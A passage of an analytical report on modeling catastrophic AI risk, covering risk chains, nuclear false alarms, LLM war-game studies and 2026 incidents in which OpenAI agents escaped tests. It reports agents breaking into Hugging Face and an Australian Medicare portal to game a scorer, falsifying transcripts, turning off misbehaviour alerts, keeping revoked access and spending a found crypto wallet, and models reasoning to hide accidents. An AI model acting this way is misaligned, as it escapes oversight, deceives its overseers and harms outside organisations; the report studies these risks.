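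Its companion, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), uses a modified Delphi process to obtain many of the numbers, because historical data are scarce. Following a chain therefore still requires expert opinion, but it replaces one very large question with several smaller ones, some of which experts may be better able to answer.

### A chain with invented numbers

One possible chain begins as an accident and ends as miscalculation. An AI agent escapes from a test, which happens 0.2 times a year, or once in five years. It disrupts a critical system in another country (probability 0.1), that country's government mistakes the disruption for an attack (0.1), and the government retaliates (0.05). All four numbers are invented. The table shows the result and how it changes if every number is really a third as large or three times as large.

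| Step | A third | Estimate | Three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent escapes a test, per year | 0.067 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| It disrupts a critical foreign system | 0.033 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| The government takes this for an attack | 0.033 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| The government retaliates | 0.017 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| **Retaliation, per year** | **1 in 810,000** | **1 in 10,000** | **1 in 123** |

If the estimate for each of four steps could be off by a factor of three in either direction, the combined estimate could be off by a factor of 3⁴, or 81, in either direction. The top of the range is then 6,561 times the bottom.

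The result reaches either extreme only if all four errors are in the same direction. If each estimate is equally likely to be three times too high or three times too low, and the errors are independent, the chance of an 81-fold error is 1 in 8, the chance of a ninefold error is 1 in 2, and the chance that the errors cancel out is 3 in 8. The average is about 1 in 1,300, nearly eight times the central figure, because an underestimate adds more to the average than an overestimate takes away. Analysts who want an expected loss should use that average. They should also question whether the errors are independent, since someone who is too alarmed about one step may well be too alarmed about the rest.

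The steps may also be linked. Suppose two countries are in crisis a tenth of the time. In a crisis, the chance that a government misreads the disruption is 0.55 and the chance that it then retaliates is 0.32. In calm periods, the chances are 0.05 and 0.02. These average to the same 0.1 and 0.05 as before, but the high values now occur together, so the chance of retaliation rises to about 1 in 2,700 a year, almost four times the original figure.

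Bayesian networks can represent such links as diagrams of connected events, in which the probability of each event depends on the outcomes of the events that feed into it. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), researchers have proposed them for cyber risks because they allow more detailed attack scenarios and make better use of expert judgement about attackers. But each link needs a number too, and Jackson and colleagues note that experts struggle to give well-calibrated ones.

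The first of the four numbers in the chain is the easiest to check. Developers can count escapes, and if they happened once a year instead of once in five years, the estimate would rise to 1 in 2,000. The last number is mostly guesswork, because no government has yet retaliated for an AI agent's escape. The estimate also covers only this one chain. A full estimate would have to include every other way an escape could lead to war, and any path the analyst fails to think of counts as zero.

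Broad bands hide this uncertainty. Suppose the retaliation meant nuclear war between major powers, which falls in the top severity level, starting at 500 million deaths. Raising the annual probability from 1 in 810,000 to 1 in 123 would raise the risk level in the 2025 framework only from 7 to 8. But with 500 million deaths, the expected loss would rise from about 600 deaths a year to about four million.

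### Analysts who give no probabilities

Some researchers trace pathways without assigning numbers to them. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes how a hazard could lead to an event and then a harm for each of six risks. For each risk, the last column below adds the closest of the four routes.

| Risk | Hazard | Event | Harm | Closest route |
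|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Model that can help make them | Someone releases a weapon | Mass injury and death | Misuse |
| Cyber offence | Model with hacking abilities | Cyberattack | Damage to infrastructure, worse conflicts | Misuse |
| Sudden loss of control | Superintelligent AI | AI makes bioweapons and drones | Human extinction | Accident, after a capability jump |
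| Gradual loss of control | AI with general abilities | AI displaces human workers | Humans lose autonomy | Accident, in part |
| Environmental | Energy-hungry data centres | Greater use of high-carbon energy | Environmental damage | None |
| Geopolitical | Unstable relations between states | Any event | War | Miscalculation |

Chin also compares the risks along seven dimensions: whether anyone intends the harm, whether the AI succeeds or fails at its task, whether a human or an AI acts, whether one agent or several are involved, whether causes lead straight to effects or form feedback loops, whether outsiders bear the harm, and whether the harm is direct or indirect. The weapons and cyber pathways are intentional and fairly direct, while the geopolitical pathway is unintentional and indirect and involves many feedback loops.

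This makes warnings hard to design, because nobody can write a useful trigger for "any event". Chin concludes that measures against geopolitical risk have more to do with managing relations between states than with how companies develop AI. That may be too pessimistic, because a more detailed pathway, like the escaped agent above, contains events that somebody could report.

Little historical data exists on how likely these pathways are. Chin cites Chile's 1973 military coup as the precedent for a sudden loss of control to AI. The coup shows how quickly an established government can lose power, but it is no basis for estimating the probability of an AI takeover.

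Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) decline to give probabilities in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. They use a version of failure-mode analysis, in which engineers list the ways a system can fail and what would follow. They examine how AI could lead to extinction, permanent collapse or a permanent loss of human influence, and which barriers would have to fail first.

Their main reason is that evidence for one step does not support the whole pathway. An agent's escape is evidence that agents can escape, but not that humanity would fail to recover from a disaster that followed. The pathways also overlap, so nobody can combine their risks without a tested model of how the pathways interact.

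Sienicki and Sienicki also object to multiplying general factors, such as capability, autonomy and persistence, into one score. A zero for any factor would make the whole score zero, yet a person could do great harm with an AI system that had no autonomy. The objection does not apply to the chain above, where each number is the probability of an event in one specified sequence. If no agent escapes, that sequence cannot happen, so its probability should be zero.

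Even a reliable probability of catastrophe would not give the probability of extinction or another permanent loss. In simplified notation, Sienicki and Sienicki write:

P(permanent loss) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(permanent loss without a catastrophe)

Q is the probability that humanity avoids any permanent loss if the catastrophe happens. If, for illustration, the chance of catastrophe is 2 per cent and Q is 90 per cent, the first term is 0.2 per cent. The second term covers slower changes, such as people handing decisions to AI until they can no longer take them back. There is no past event from which to estimate Q or the second term.

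Declining to estimate the probability of extinction is reasonable on these grounds, but it is less helpful to an official with a limited budget, who must prioritise some dangers and so relies on a view of their probabilities, stated or not. Sienicki and Sienicki do propose narrower questions that researchers could answer: how often people detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time, how often they then intervene successfully, and how often essential services recover after a disruption. They count detection as timely only if an effective response is still possible, and an early warning has to meet the same condition.

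### The engineering score and its fault

Sienicki and Sienicki also avoid the score that engineers often use in failure-mode analysis. Engineers rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detectability (a higher number means it is harder to detect). They multiply the three ratings and deal with the highest-scoring failures first.

Very different dangers can receive the same score. A failure with the worst possible consequences that almost never happens and is moderately hard to detect scores 10 × 1 × 5 = 50. A failure with moderate consequences that happens fairly often and is easy to detect scores 5 × 5 × 2 = 50.

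The ratings only put failures in order. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but not necessarily twice as bad. Suppose a 10 means a million deaths and a 5 means 100, while an occurrence of 1 means once in 10,000 years and a 5 means once in 100 years. The rare failure would then cause an average of 100 deaths a year and the common one an average of one, although both score 50. The two may also need different remedies. People will usually notice the common failure, so a reporting scheme could start with it, while the rare one may first need better detection.

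Keeping the ratings separate avoids the problem. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* gives each scenario one mark out of ten for likelihood and another for the chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe. Martin puts scenarios with high marks on both first, but also keeps track of those with a high mark on only one. Martin acknowledges that the marks are based on intuition, so they can suggest what to study next but not how much to spend on it.

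### What the models are good for

A chain of events is a poor way to compare one danger with another when its lowest and highest estimates differ by a factor of thousands. It could show that an accidental war was a bigger threat than an engineered pandemic only if the estimates for the two were very far apart. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that precision matters less for global catastrophes, because even a probability far below 1 per cent can mean a large expected loss. This is a good reason to take such a danger seriously, but it does not help to rank several of them, because it applies to each.

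Chains are much more reliable for comparing measures against the same danger. Suppose a prompt message would halve the chance that the foreign government takes the disruption caused by the agent for an attack. The probability of retaliation would also halve, whether it started at 1 in 810,000 or 1 in 123. If better containment would prevent a third of escapes at the same cost, the message would do more to prevent this war, and errors in the other steps would not change that ranking. But containment would also reduce the risk of every other harm that begins with an escape. An analyst would see this only by comparing several chains to find the steps they share.

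Writing out the steps also makes disagreements easier to investigate. Two analysts whose overall risk estimates differ tenfold may agree on every step except how often governments mistake accidents for attacks. They could then run exercises with officials to study that step.

Developers will build such models anyway. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on companies that sign it to model the most serious risks using "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, report no consensus on what those methods are. They recommend combining the models with independent evaluation and setting up institutions to keep the models up to date. Independent evaluation matters because small biases multiply as easily as honest errors do. A developer that halved each of the four numbers in the chain would make the danger look 16 times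 smaller, and an outsider might still find each number reasonable.

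## Miscalculation between states: the nuclear record and military AI

Governments had to interpret alarming signals from machines long before AI agents existed. During the Cold War, the nuclear powers used radars and satellites to watch for attacks, and some of these systems reported attacks that were not happening. That period left the longest record of how miscalculation begins, what stops it and how much notifications help.

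### Two false alarms

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite system Oko reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Relations were unusually bad because less than four weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, suspected a fault, because ground radars showed nothing and he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He waited for confirmation, which never came. The satellites' sensors had registered sunlight on high clouds as the flames of rockets.

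Petrov's doubts were also statistically sound. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000, that the system would almost certainly detect one, and that it raises a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. Only about 1 alarm in 100 would then be real. In a severe crisis, when the daily chance of attack might be 1 in 1,000, about half the alarms would be real, so an officer would have far more reason to believe an alarm even though the system was no more reliable.

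On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage research rocket from northern Norway to study the aurora. On radar it resembled a missile from an American submarine, and Russian officials briefly took it for a nuclear attack (Nuclear Museum, *Nuclear Close Calls*, 2018). Russia's nuclear forces went on high alert for about eight minutes, and President Boris Yeltsin activated the briefcase that would have let him authorise retaliation. The alert ended once it was clear that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

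Norway had told Russia and other countries about the launch weeks in advance. The warning did not prevent the alert because it never reached the radar crews or anyone else who could have used it.

Historians disagree about how close such events came to war. Podvig (2025), who studies Russia's nuclear forces, argues that their danger has to be judged in the context of nuclear doctrine, operations and command. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and senior officers and political leaders would still have had to believe his warning. In 1995, Yeltsin had little reason to expect an American attack. Chatham House, a London think tank, compares these two cases with Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983, partly to study how the security environment affects nuclear decisions. However, Bennett, in a chapter for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, writes that case studies of Able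 Archer and the Cuban missile crisis revealed much higher risks than top decision-makers understood at the time.

### What the Cold War agreements required

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American staff took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of the Soviet leader's messages. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up the hotline, a permanent link between Washington and Moscow that neither side was obliged to use. It carried written text, which gave each side time to translate accurately and think before answering.

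The hotline's clearest success came in the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were going to help the ship. Without that message, the Soviet Union might have thought the United States was joining the war. The hotline could also carry statements the recipient did not believe. In December 1979, President Jimmy Carter used it to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for help.

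A 1971 agreement also required each side to tell the other immediately about any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion, or if its warning systems detected unidentified objects that could create a risk of nuclear war. This is probably the closest Cold War precedent for reporting a runaway AI system, because it asked governments to admit to events they had not intended.

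The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972 to curb harassment between their warships and aircraft. It banned simulated attacks on the other side's ships, set signals for manoeuvres, and required several days' notice of actions that would endanger ships or aircraft. Officers from both navies met every year to review complaints. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre describe the agreement as a perceived success in reducing accidental escalation. But it did not end deliberate confrontations. In 1988, Soviet ships intentionally bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

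Later that year, the two countries agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of a long-range land-based or submarine-launched ballistic missile. Each notice had to state the planned date, launch area and impact area. The notices went through permanently staffed centres that the two governments had set up under a 1987 agreement. The trigger for a notice was simple, and each side could check many notices against its own radar data. The agreement did not cover Norwegian research rockets, but a wider trigger would not have helped in 1995, because Norway sent a notice anyway.

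The launch notices have also continued despite bad relations. In 2023 Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, but said it would keep giving notice of launches under the 1988 agreement. New START expired in February 2026, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Governments can evidently keep exchanging notifications, which demand little of them, even after they stop accepting more demanding limits.

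It is much harder to show that any of these agreements prevented a war. We can't know what would have happened in the Cold War without them, and the governments that signed them already wanted to avoid an accidental war. Results elsewhere are mixed. CNAS notes that the United States and China signed agreements on encounters at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014, yet incidents continued. Similar measures did not prevent the border clashes between India and China in 2020, but both sides generally kept their agreement not to use firearms, which probably saved lives.

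### How AI could make misreadings more likely

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* argues that the Cold War's record of no direct war between the great powers reflects successful management of a high risk. That success depended on direct communication, hours in which to decide, patrons who could restrain their allies, and a shared understanding of which actions would lead to nuclear war. The paper represents the danger from a smaller conflict as a product:

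P(great-power war, given smaller conflicts) = rate of smaller conflicts × rate of great-power involvement × rate of escalation × (1 − rate of de-escalation)

The last term can matter a great deal. If governments defuse 99 per cent of escalating crises, 1 per cent end in war. If AI reduces their success rate to 98 per cent, twice as many end in war.

Speed is one reason their success rate might fall. American and Chinese writers have suggested that AI could make combat too fast for people to control. A military that keeps people in charge of each decision might then fear losing to one that does not. CNAS warns that commanders could lose control of escalation and might struggle to end a war they had decided to stop. An autonomous submarine without a radio link would not receive a ceasefire order. A similar problem arose in 1815, when soldiers fought the Battle of New Orleans after diplomats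 had signed a peace treaty.

AI systems are also opaque to opponents. Satellite photographs can reveal missile silos, but not how a drone's software will respond to a warning shot. If the drone fires, the other side must decide whether the drone's government ordered the attack, its programmers made a mistake, or the system did something nobody expected. CNAS added in 2021 that machines could not understand an instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". That part of the argument is now weaker because current language models can interpret such orders, though an opponent still cannot see how the system interpreted them.

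Two automated systems can also produce a result that neither owner wanted. CNAS cites a 2011 case in which two booksellers' pricing programs raised the price of a book about flies to more than $23 million. One program set its price slightly below the other seller's, while the other set its price about 27 per cent above the first's. Each rule was simple and fairly sensible, but together they raised both prices by more than a quarter each round. Automated military responses could escalate in the same way if each side programmed its system to answer every attack with a slightly stronger one.

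False data is harder to guard against. Machine learning usually needs many examples, and a warning system has no recordings of a large nuclear attack to learn from. People also tend to trust automated answers too much. The false report about the Chinese ship's cargo looked more credible because AI had put it into the standard format. AI could also reduce some of these dangers. CNAS acknowledges that better intelligence analysis might give governments a clearer view of one another's forces. A second system that checked alarms against sensors other than the faulty satellites could have helped Petrov.

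### Language models in simulated crises

To study how AI might advise leaders, researchers have had language models play the leaders in simulations. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), all five models tested showed some escalation, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Each simulation covered 14 days, and the models chose from 27 actions, from negotiating to starting a war, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025).

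Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran longer games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models led fictional nuclear powers in seven kinds of crisis. On each turn they assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. Both sides moved at the same time, with 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

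At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for battlefield targets, in 95 per cent of the games. The exception was a game in which GPT-5.2 played itself. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change, but the result fits the worry about shorter decision times.

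Payne also simulated accidents. The program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model knew the change was unintended. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games. They caused two of the tournament's three all-out nuclear wars, both by raising a nuclear escalation that GPT-5.2 had chosen. Some models reasoned that not disclosing an accident could help them. After one accident, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might now think it unpredictable and that it could exploit this. Notifying an opponent of an accident works only if the sender would rather look careless than dangerous, so a leader who thinks this way will not do it.

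In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) got a very different result. Their AI players led two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, in a border dispute and set their own goals. The players avoided war, and did so again after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms. This suggests that the goals written into a game may cause much of the escalation that other researchers attribute to the models. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They also let players describe their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, and acknowledge that they do not know which difference from Payne's games mattered.

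In the largest study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models single questions instead of running games. They used 151 scenarios, varied details such as the country the model was advising, and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, each model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using them ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. That share averaged 31 per cent when the models advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States.

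Payne's figure of 95 per cent is the share of games in which either player used a nuclear weapon, while the figure of under 2 per cent is the share of individual answers that included nuclear use, so the two are closer than they look. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision independently had a 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, the highest rate that Jensen and colleagues found, about 45 per cent of games would include at least one use. The remaining gap probably comes from the design of the games, the particular models and the way each side reacts to the other.

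None of these studies predicts what states will do. Payne calls his scenarios deliberately artificial and says that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of such decisions, and Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed the same principle in November 2024. The multiple-choice questions also left out private messages and requests for more information, both of which a hotline allows. Jensen and colleagues did not put the same questions to people, so we don't know whether experts would have threatened nuclear force less often.

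The experiments are more informative about AI as an adviser. In the escalation scenarios, a model was asked each question five times and gave the same answer every time to only 43 per cent of them. For 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officials who each asked the same question once could therefore get opposite advice on whether to threaten nuclear war. Asking several times would expose the inconsistency, but an official with ten minutes to brief a president might not do so.

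### What became of the 2021 proposals

Horowitz and Scharre described 13 confidence-building measures for military AI, more as ideas to examine than as recommendations. The table groups the four that concern testing and safety research.

| Proposal | Drawback, according to CNAS | Adoption |
|---|---|---|
| National principles for military AI | Ring hollow if a state ignores them | United States (2020), NATO (2021) |
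| Unofficial talks between academics | Commit governments to nothing | Already under way in 2021 |
| Talks between militaries | Hardest when most needed | Limited |
| Code of conduct | May be vague, or expose states that comply to those that cheat | In part: US-led declaration of 2023, without China or Russia |
| Better testing and shared safety research | Could make a rival's weapons work better | In part: the 2023 declaration includes testing |
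| Agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems | States may gain by breaking the rules | No general agreement |
| Markings that show how autonomous a system is | Others may misunderstand or distrust them | No known adopter |
| Areas closed to autonomous systems | May look like giving up a territorial claim | No known adopter |
| Human control of nuclear launches | Rules out automatic retaliation, which might deter a first strike | Stated in some form by seven nuclear-armed states |
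| No nuclear weapons on uncrewed aircraft or submarines | Some states may want them to survive a first strike | No known agreement |

Governments have mostly adopted general statements. The promise of human control has the widest support among nuclear-armed states, and it is well worth keeping because it prevents a malfunction from launching weapons directly. But it would not have prevented either famous false alarm. People were in control both times, and the danger was that they would act on false information.

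Of the proposals, the agreement on autonomous incidents most directly addresses the cause of miscalculation. It would set rules for encounters between autonomous ships and aircraft, and could require states to share information before deploying them in disputed areas. It could also include a hotline for use during incidents. One possible rule is that an autonomous system never fires first. Rivals could see whether a system obeyed this rule even if they could not inspect its code. Such rules last only while states benefit from keeping them. Before the First World War, the law of naval warfare required attackers to stop and search merchant ships. Submarines could not do this without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, and the rules collapsed.

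### Judging a record of near misses

*Too Close for Comfort*, a Chatham House report by Lewis and Pelopidas (2014), documents 13 occasions between 1962 and 2002 when nuclear weapons were almost used inadvertently, or about one every three years. Aghlani (2015), in a summary with the same title, concludes that the risk is much higher than people have long assumed. Lewis and Pelopidas observe that many people, especially in nuclear-armed countries, regard the decades since 1945 as an era of successful restraint.

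The count alone cannot establish that. If each of the 13 events had a 20 per cent chance of ending in nuclear use, the chance of avoiding it every time would be only 5.5 per cent, so a figure that high is unlikely. But with a 5 per cent chance each time, the chance of avoiding it in all 13 would be about half, and with a 0.1 per cent chance it would be almost certain. At one near miss every three years, the 5 and 0.1 per cent figures imply annual risks of about 1.6 and 0.03 per cent. The record is consistent with both, although the first is 50 times the second.

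Survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from cases that survived some danger, makes the nuclear record harder to interpret. The bias is strongest for the most severe outcomes. If a nuclear war had destroyed the countries that keep the archives, no historians would be left to count it, so any surviving record would show no such war however high the risk had been. Payne similarly suggests that the taboo against nuclear weapons may look stronger than it is because people can observe only crises that ended without nuclear use. That argument goes too far for smaller events, because a single nuclear weapon used in a regional war would have left plenty of witnesses. The absence of such use since 1945 is therefore evidence of restraint.

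The nuclear record probably exaggerates how reliably people catch errors. Petrov is famous because he doubted the alarm and turned out to be right. If another officer had believed a false alarm and started a war, there might be nobody left to study the mistake. This is a reason for caution when governments promise that a human will check an AI system's output.

Lists of near misses omit events that governments keep secret and may include events that several further safeguards would have stopped. Even so, it is reasonable to expect that false alarms will recur and that few will lead to war. The annual probability of catastrophe is low but uncertain by at least a factor of ten. A nuclear war between major powers could kill hundreds of millions of people, more than almost any other danger. AI could raise the probability of catastrophe, but no one has measured by how much.

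Notifications are unusually well suited to part of this route because the immediate cause is often missing information. They work best when one state does something harmless that looks threatening, such as launching a research rocket. Notice of a military exercise helps if the recipient does not suspect that the exercise is cover for an attack. Notifications help much less when nothing has happened. In the 1983 false alarm, the United States had launched no missiles and so had nothing to announce. Moscow would have had to ask, and to believe the answer within minutes. If an AI agent attacks a foreign network on its own, there is a real event to report, but the government responsible may not know about it.

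## Accidents: the OpenAI agent break-ins of 2026

In the two best-documented AI accidents of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government health website in June and into Hugging Face in July. Even OpenAI, which was running the agents, did not know about the attacks while they were happening.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack grew out of an OpenAI test of how well two of its models could hack. OpenAI gave the models hacking problems and switched off some of their usual safeguards. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent and never meant to release. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI later gave the dates in a technical report.

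| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training start leaving one another messages, and some reach the internet. An internal team sees part of this |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to the hacking test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken over an internal software service. They repair it, and tests resume on 7 July |
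| 8 July | Agents reach the internet another way and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects the intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in, having told the police. It does not know who the attacker is |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether OpenAI's own data is affected |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI leads staff to the agents' files |
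| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face login credentials in the files and contacts the company. The two compare evidence and see that they are probably investigating the same incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Nine days passed between the start of the break-in and OpenAI's first message identifying its agents as the likely attackers. The agents had gone from a single Hugging Face server to administrative control over several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. They ran code on 41 servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with the company's public models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) reported a week later that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. The direct harm was mostly lost secrets and a great deal of staff time.

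About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. OpenAI's own report does not give the number of agents that took part, but the company confirmed the figure of 700, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

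Many of these agents had received unintentionally impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. They worked out the answers within hours, but expected the scorer to check how they had got them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check the agents expected.

The evidence about scale is stronger than the evidence about motives. OpenAI chose the dates and questions that METR could investigate, and it could redact non-public information. METR said that its report noted any redaction important to its conclusions, but admitted to weighing the risk that a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. The transcripts were so long that AI agents did much of the reading, and the agents under investigation had falsified small parts of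 about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR checked. In LessWrong comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, readers complained that the investigators could not question the research model and that one of the models reading the transcripts had taken part in the attack. One reader argued that nobody should call such a report independent. That is too dismissive of findings that embarrassed OpenAI, but an investigator who depends on the company for access to the next incident is in a weak position.

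### The Medicare portal

The Australian case took longer to become public, although far less happened. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending for an internal test. When a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, blocked access to some information, the agent broke in and read non-public files.

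These held aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Marles also said the agent's visits to three other Australian websites had been entirely normal. That is hard to reconcile with the later documents, which describe a failed attempt to get non-public data from one of the three, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

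Most news reports gave the delay as 84 days, counting from the American date of the break-in to OpenAI's first message. The prime minister's office heard about the break-in nine days after that message. The whole delay, in Australian time, breaks down as follows.

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in until OpenAI recorded it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI's record until its email to the government | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
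| Email until the prime minister's office knew | 10 to 19 September | 9 |
| **Total** | | **92** |

The first stage was the longest and might have lasted indefinitely. OpenAI found the break-in only because, after the Hugging Face attack, it searched the records of billions of past agent runs. The government's own systems had also missed it, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese asked investigators to find out why.

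OpenAI said it spent the second stage "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, since a mistaken admission would have wasted time, but OpenAI could have sent a first message saying that the facts were provisional. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email. If so, the company had a much better channel than the one it used.

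The email went to a mailbox where the public reports security flaws. It said an OpenAI model had read files on the server, but its subject was a "security vulnerability", so it read more like a tip than an admission. Nobody opened it for a day and a half. Staff did not confirm the flaw until 15 September, and TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that they told Australia's signals intelligence agency the same day. Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time. Five days later OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force to help prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

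### Nineteen published cases

In mid-September OpenAI started publishing such cases under a new disclosure framework. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported the first six, along with a new process for staff to report problems internally. By 16 October the list had grown to 19. The most recent four all dated from June, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, noted that OpenAI rated two of them critical. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* describes all four:

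- An agent changed an organisation's internal system, kept its access after someone reversed the changes, and downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data (critical).
- An agent downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website that had refused its request (critical).
- An agent found a cryptocurrency wallet and bought something with it, reasoning that the money was probably abandoned.
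- An agent connected to the internet from a test that should have kept it offline, and continued after finishing its task.

On 20 October OpenAI disclosed that, during two coding tasks, agents had weakened an internal system for detecting misbehaviour. Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, reported that OpenAI listed no outside victims and had no satisfying explanation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Anthropic has also reported agents that escaped test environments to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies.

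It is tempting to turn 19 cases in about nine months into a rate of roughly two a month. But a list like this depends on three things:

published cases = actual cases × share detected × share published

The true number of cases would be 76 if OpenAI detected half of them and published half of those, or 190 if it detected a tenth and published all of those. Nobody outside the company knows either share, and OpenAI can only guess at the share it detected. In the hospital case, another AI model graded the agent's work and did not consistently flag what the agent had done.

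Most of the 19 cases happened in May or June. Agents may have behaved unusually badly in those months, when OpenAI was training the persistent research model, but late detection could produce the same pattern. OpenAI found three of the four June cases only in August or September, so by October it may not yet have found many of the cases from late summer. A falling count in the latest months is therefore poor evidence of improvement.

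Incident counts also depend on the unit, since the Hugging Face attack counts as one incident but involved 700 agents. Comparisons between companies are even less reliable, because a developer with no published cases may have safer agents, weaker monitoring or a more cautious legal department. Ranking developers by published cases penalizes those that look hardest for incidents. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, which would at least make one year comparable with the next.

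The cases set a minimum for how often agents escape. The invented chain from an escaped agent to a war assumed one escape every five years, but in 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into two outside organisations within a month. At two such events a year, with the other numbers unchanged, the chain's estimated chance of retaliation rises from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 1,000. The probability of the second step, in which the agent disrupts a critical system in another country, is still a guess because no published case describes such a disruption.

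As with the 13 nuclear near misses, the harmless outcomes are weak evidence of safety. A run of 19 comparable incidents without a catastrophe shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the chance of catastrophe is below about 15 per cent per incident. The true chance is surely far lower, but that belief has to rest on knowledge of what today's agents can do and how people stop them, rather than on the number of harmless incidents.

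### Chernobyl and the duty to notify

Nuclear power has already had an accident that the responsible party did not report. Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. Moscow received reports of the accident that day but told no other country. On the morning of 28 April, a radiation monitor at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away, detected contamination on a worker's shoes. Swedish officials ruled out a leak of their own, traced the material using wind patterns, and asked the Soviet government, which at first denied knowing of any accident. Soviet television announced the accident that evening, nearly 68 hours after the explosion.

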